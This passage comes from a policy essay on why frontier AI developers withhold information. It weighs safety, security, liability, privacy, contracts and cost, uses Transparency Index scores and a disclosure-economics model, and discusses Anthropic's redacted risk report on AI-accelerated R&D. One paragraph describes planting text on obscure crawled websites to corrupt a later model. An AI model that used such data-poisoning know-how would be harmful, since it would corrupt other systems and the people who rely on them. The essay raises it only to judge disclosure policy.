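OpenAI's appeal to safety in 2023 is harder to judge, because knowing a model's size doesn't tell anyone how to build anything. The appeal makes more sense as a worry that publishing methods could help less careful developers build equally dangerous models sooner. Anthropic's explanation for the November redactions could reflect the same worry, or just a wish to stay ahead. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart, because the same redaction serves both. They can partly test the explanation by checking whether the company will show the material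 to people who can't use it to compete. Anthropic showed it to METR but has so far refused to show it to the committee.

On security, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, cites the experience of computer security, where hiding how a system works has been a poor defence and coordinated reporting of flaws has made systems safer. That experience applies better to flaws a company can fix than to knowledge that stays dangerous. Even for fixable flaws, it supports telling the company before the public.

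The security argument is weakest when companies use it to withhold general descriptions. Anthropic and Google disclosed to the FMTI how they protect their model weights, even though they cited security as a reason for withholding other items. Wan and colleagues think a company can give the level of detail the index requires with little or no loss of security. For example, it could describe who must approve access to the weights without publishing its firewall settings.

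It is harder to judge whether companies should withhold a list of the websites they crawl. An attacker who knew which obscure sites a company collects could plant text on them to corrupt a later model. But this would justify leaving out only the small sites that the company plans to crawl again, since the biggest sources are easy to guess.

### Liability, privacy and contracts

Companies are often right that disclosure will get them sued, as Meta's experience with Books3 suggests. Wan and colleagues similarly argue that reporting a risk found in safety tests may make it easier for customers to sue the company if the risk later causes harm. Only four of the 13 companies in the index tested for risks before release and published the results at release, whereas all 13 published their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court.

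Developers withhold a lot of information because they fear lawsuits, but that fear justifies little of the withholding, since some of the people who would sue have a good claim. Developers do have a reasonable concern that a company that discloses its risks is more likely to be punished in court than one that says nothing. Legislators could fix that by requiring the same disclosure from every company, or by limiting how plaintiffs can use a risk report that a company published in good faith.

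The strength of the free-speech objection that xAI raised in court also depends on what the company must disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that American courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty isn't too burdensome. A state could therefore more easily require a company to disclose how many chips it used than its opinion of its own catastrophic risk.

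Privacy is a strong reason not to publish conversations, since people tell chatbots about their health, money and marriages, and removing a name may not hide who they are. Very small counts can also identify someone, such as a single police referral in a small town, but national totals don't have this problem. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT shows that a company can publish detailed patterns of use without exposing conversations.

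Contracts can stop a developer from naming a data supplier or publishing what it paid for computing. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used. But the developer agreed to those contracts, and a customer that spends billions can ask for permission to publish a few figures. Nine of the 13 companies named their computing provider. Even when a contract forbids an answer, a company can say so, and the FMTI generally gives it the point if the explanation is clear.

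### The cost of preparing disclosures

The FMTI gave companies four weeks to answer 100 questions, with an extension of up to two weeks if they asked. Answering in that time is a real burden for a small company, which has to collect facts from several teams and have lawyers check them. Yet AI21 Labs and Writer did so, while several much larger companies declined to take part.

One company declined because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to other businesses, but the three highest scorers also sell to businesses. Cost is a better excuse when a company would have to measure something new, such as the water used to train one model, than when it already has the figure in its records, such as the number of accounts it has banned.

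### What the comparisons can show

IBM published much of what other companies say they can't. It earned all 34 points for data, compute and other inputs to its model. It also broke down the model's $10 million cost: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for choosing training settings, the final pre-training run and post-training. The AI company Writer estimated that its model cost $7–8 million, mostly for computing.

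These examples show that a company can collect the figures, get legal approval to publish them and deal with its suppliers. IBM's openness is therefore good evidence against the objections about cost and contracts. But it is weak evidence that OpenAI could disclose the same information without helping its competitors, because few rivals would gain much from copying a $10 million model.

Companies that stopped publishing something are more informative in one respect, because each can be compared with its own earlier practice. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training a model had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, but it gave no figure for its next model, although it clearly knew how to produce one. Competition may have made the figure more valuable to rivals, or the company may have decided that it gained nothing from publishing it.

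The type of customer seems to matter too. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, and the other nine averaged 29. But Amazon is an exception among the four, and with so few companies, nobody can separate the effect of having business customers from the effect of having fewer valuable secrets.

### Why competition doesn't force companies to speak

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a company might disclose even bad news when no law requires it. They assumed that a company can stay silent but can't lie, that proving a claim costs nothing, and that buyers know the company has the information.

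Suppose companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If every company is silent, buyers expect 50, so every company above 50 gains by proving its quality. The silent companies are then between 0 and 50, and buyers expect 25 from them. Companies above 25 therefore disclose too, and the cutoff for disclosing falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and is below 1 by the seventh round. In the end, only the worst company has no reason to disclose, and buyers correctly infer that a silent company has the lowest quality.

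Now suppose disclosure costs a company 20 points because rivals learn from it. A company at the limit, *t*, must do equally well by speaking or staying silent:

*t* − 20 = *t* ÷ 2, so *t* = 40

Every company of quality below 40 stays silent, and buyers can't tell a company of quality 39 from one of quality 0. Buyers learn even less if the best companies lose the most by disclosing. If disclosure takes away 60% of a company's quality, even a company of quality 100 keeps only 40 points by disclosing, less than the 50 it gets by staying silent. Every company then stays silent, and buyers learn nothing from the silence. Frontier developers are probably closer to this case, at least for their training methods.

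*NDAI Agreements* (2025) models a related problem, in which an inventor must reveal an idea to sell it but the buyer might steal it, so without protection the inventor holds back. The paper proposes that AI agents negotiate inside secure hardware and release the secret only if both sides agree to a deal. An evaluator could perhaps use an AI agent in similar hardware to check a company's records and take away only the conclusions. But scientists would still not see the evidence and would have to trust the agent's judgement.

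The other assumptions fail as well. Outsiders usually can't afford to check a claim about training data or internal safety tests, so an honest company gains less by making one. The theory also holds only if buyers care about the information. Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published tests of what their models can do, but only four published risk tests at release. A customer pays more for a capable model, but much of the harm from a dangerous one would fall on other people. OpenAI withheld details about GPT-4 and still became one of the world's most valuable private companies.

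Finally, buyers can draw conclusions from a company's silence only if everyone agrees on what counts as good news. A high number of banned accounts could be good or bad, so buyers can't infer anything from a company's refusal to publish it. Cheaper verification would help with claims about safety tests, but it wouldn't give any company a reason to publish its ban count.

### Objections to transparency as a remedy

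Even an accurate disclosure can mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence reflected what it believed, but it didn't tell readers how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning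 threshold.

This is a good reason not to rely on a company's own summary, but it does little to justify withholding information, because the public learned of the difference only after an outsider had read the private version and could write about it.

Long documents can also bury the important facts, and most customers will never read a 319-page card. They don't have to if specialists read it and warn them, as journalists and evaluators often do. Shortening the card would leave those specialists with less to check. A standard one-page summary would help other readers more.

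A third objection is that transparency rewards companies that say little. Byrne could write to request METR's unredacted report only because Anthropic had given METR access. A company that had never invited an evaluator wouldn't have received such a letter. Voluntary disclosure will always have this problem, and praise for candid companies is unlikely to outweigh it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. A law that applies to all developers would be simpler and would reach companies that refuse to join.

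The most important criticism is that disclosing a risk does not reduce it, and that governments may accept disclosure instead of rules that would reduce it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* discusses "transparency washing", in which a company appears open without becoming more accountable. It responds that public information, combined with clear standards, lets governments, journalists and researchers press for change together. That pressure works only if one of them can make a company act.

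Cotra's reply is more persuasive. She argues that nobody can yet write good safety standards for loss of control, because companies' claims about the risk are too vague to check and outsiders don't know what each company does about it. Her argument could become an excuse for waiting indefinitely, since there will always be more evidence to collect, but binding rules do need evidence. In her letter to the committee, White noted that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. To enforce one, a regulator would have to measure how much AI is accelerating a company's research, which would take the kind of evidence Anthropic has declined to show Parliament.
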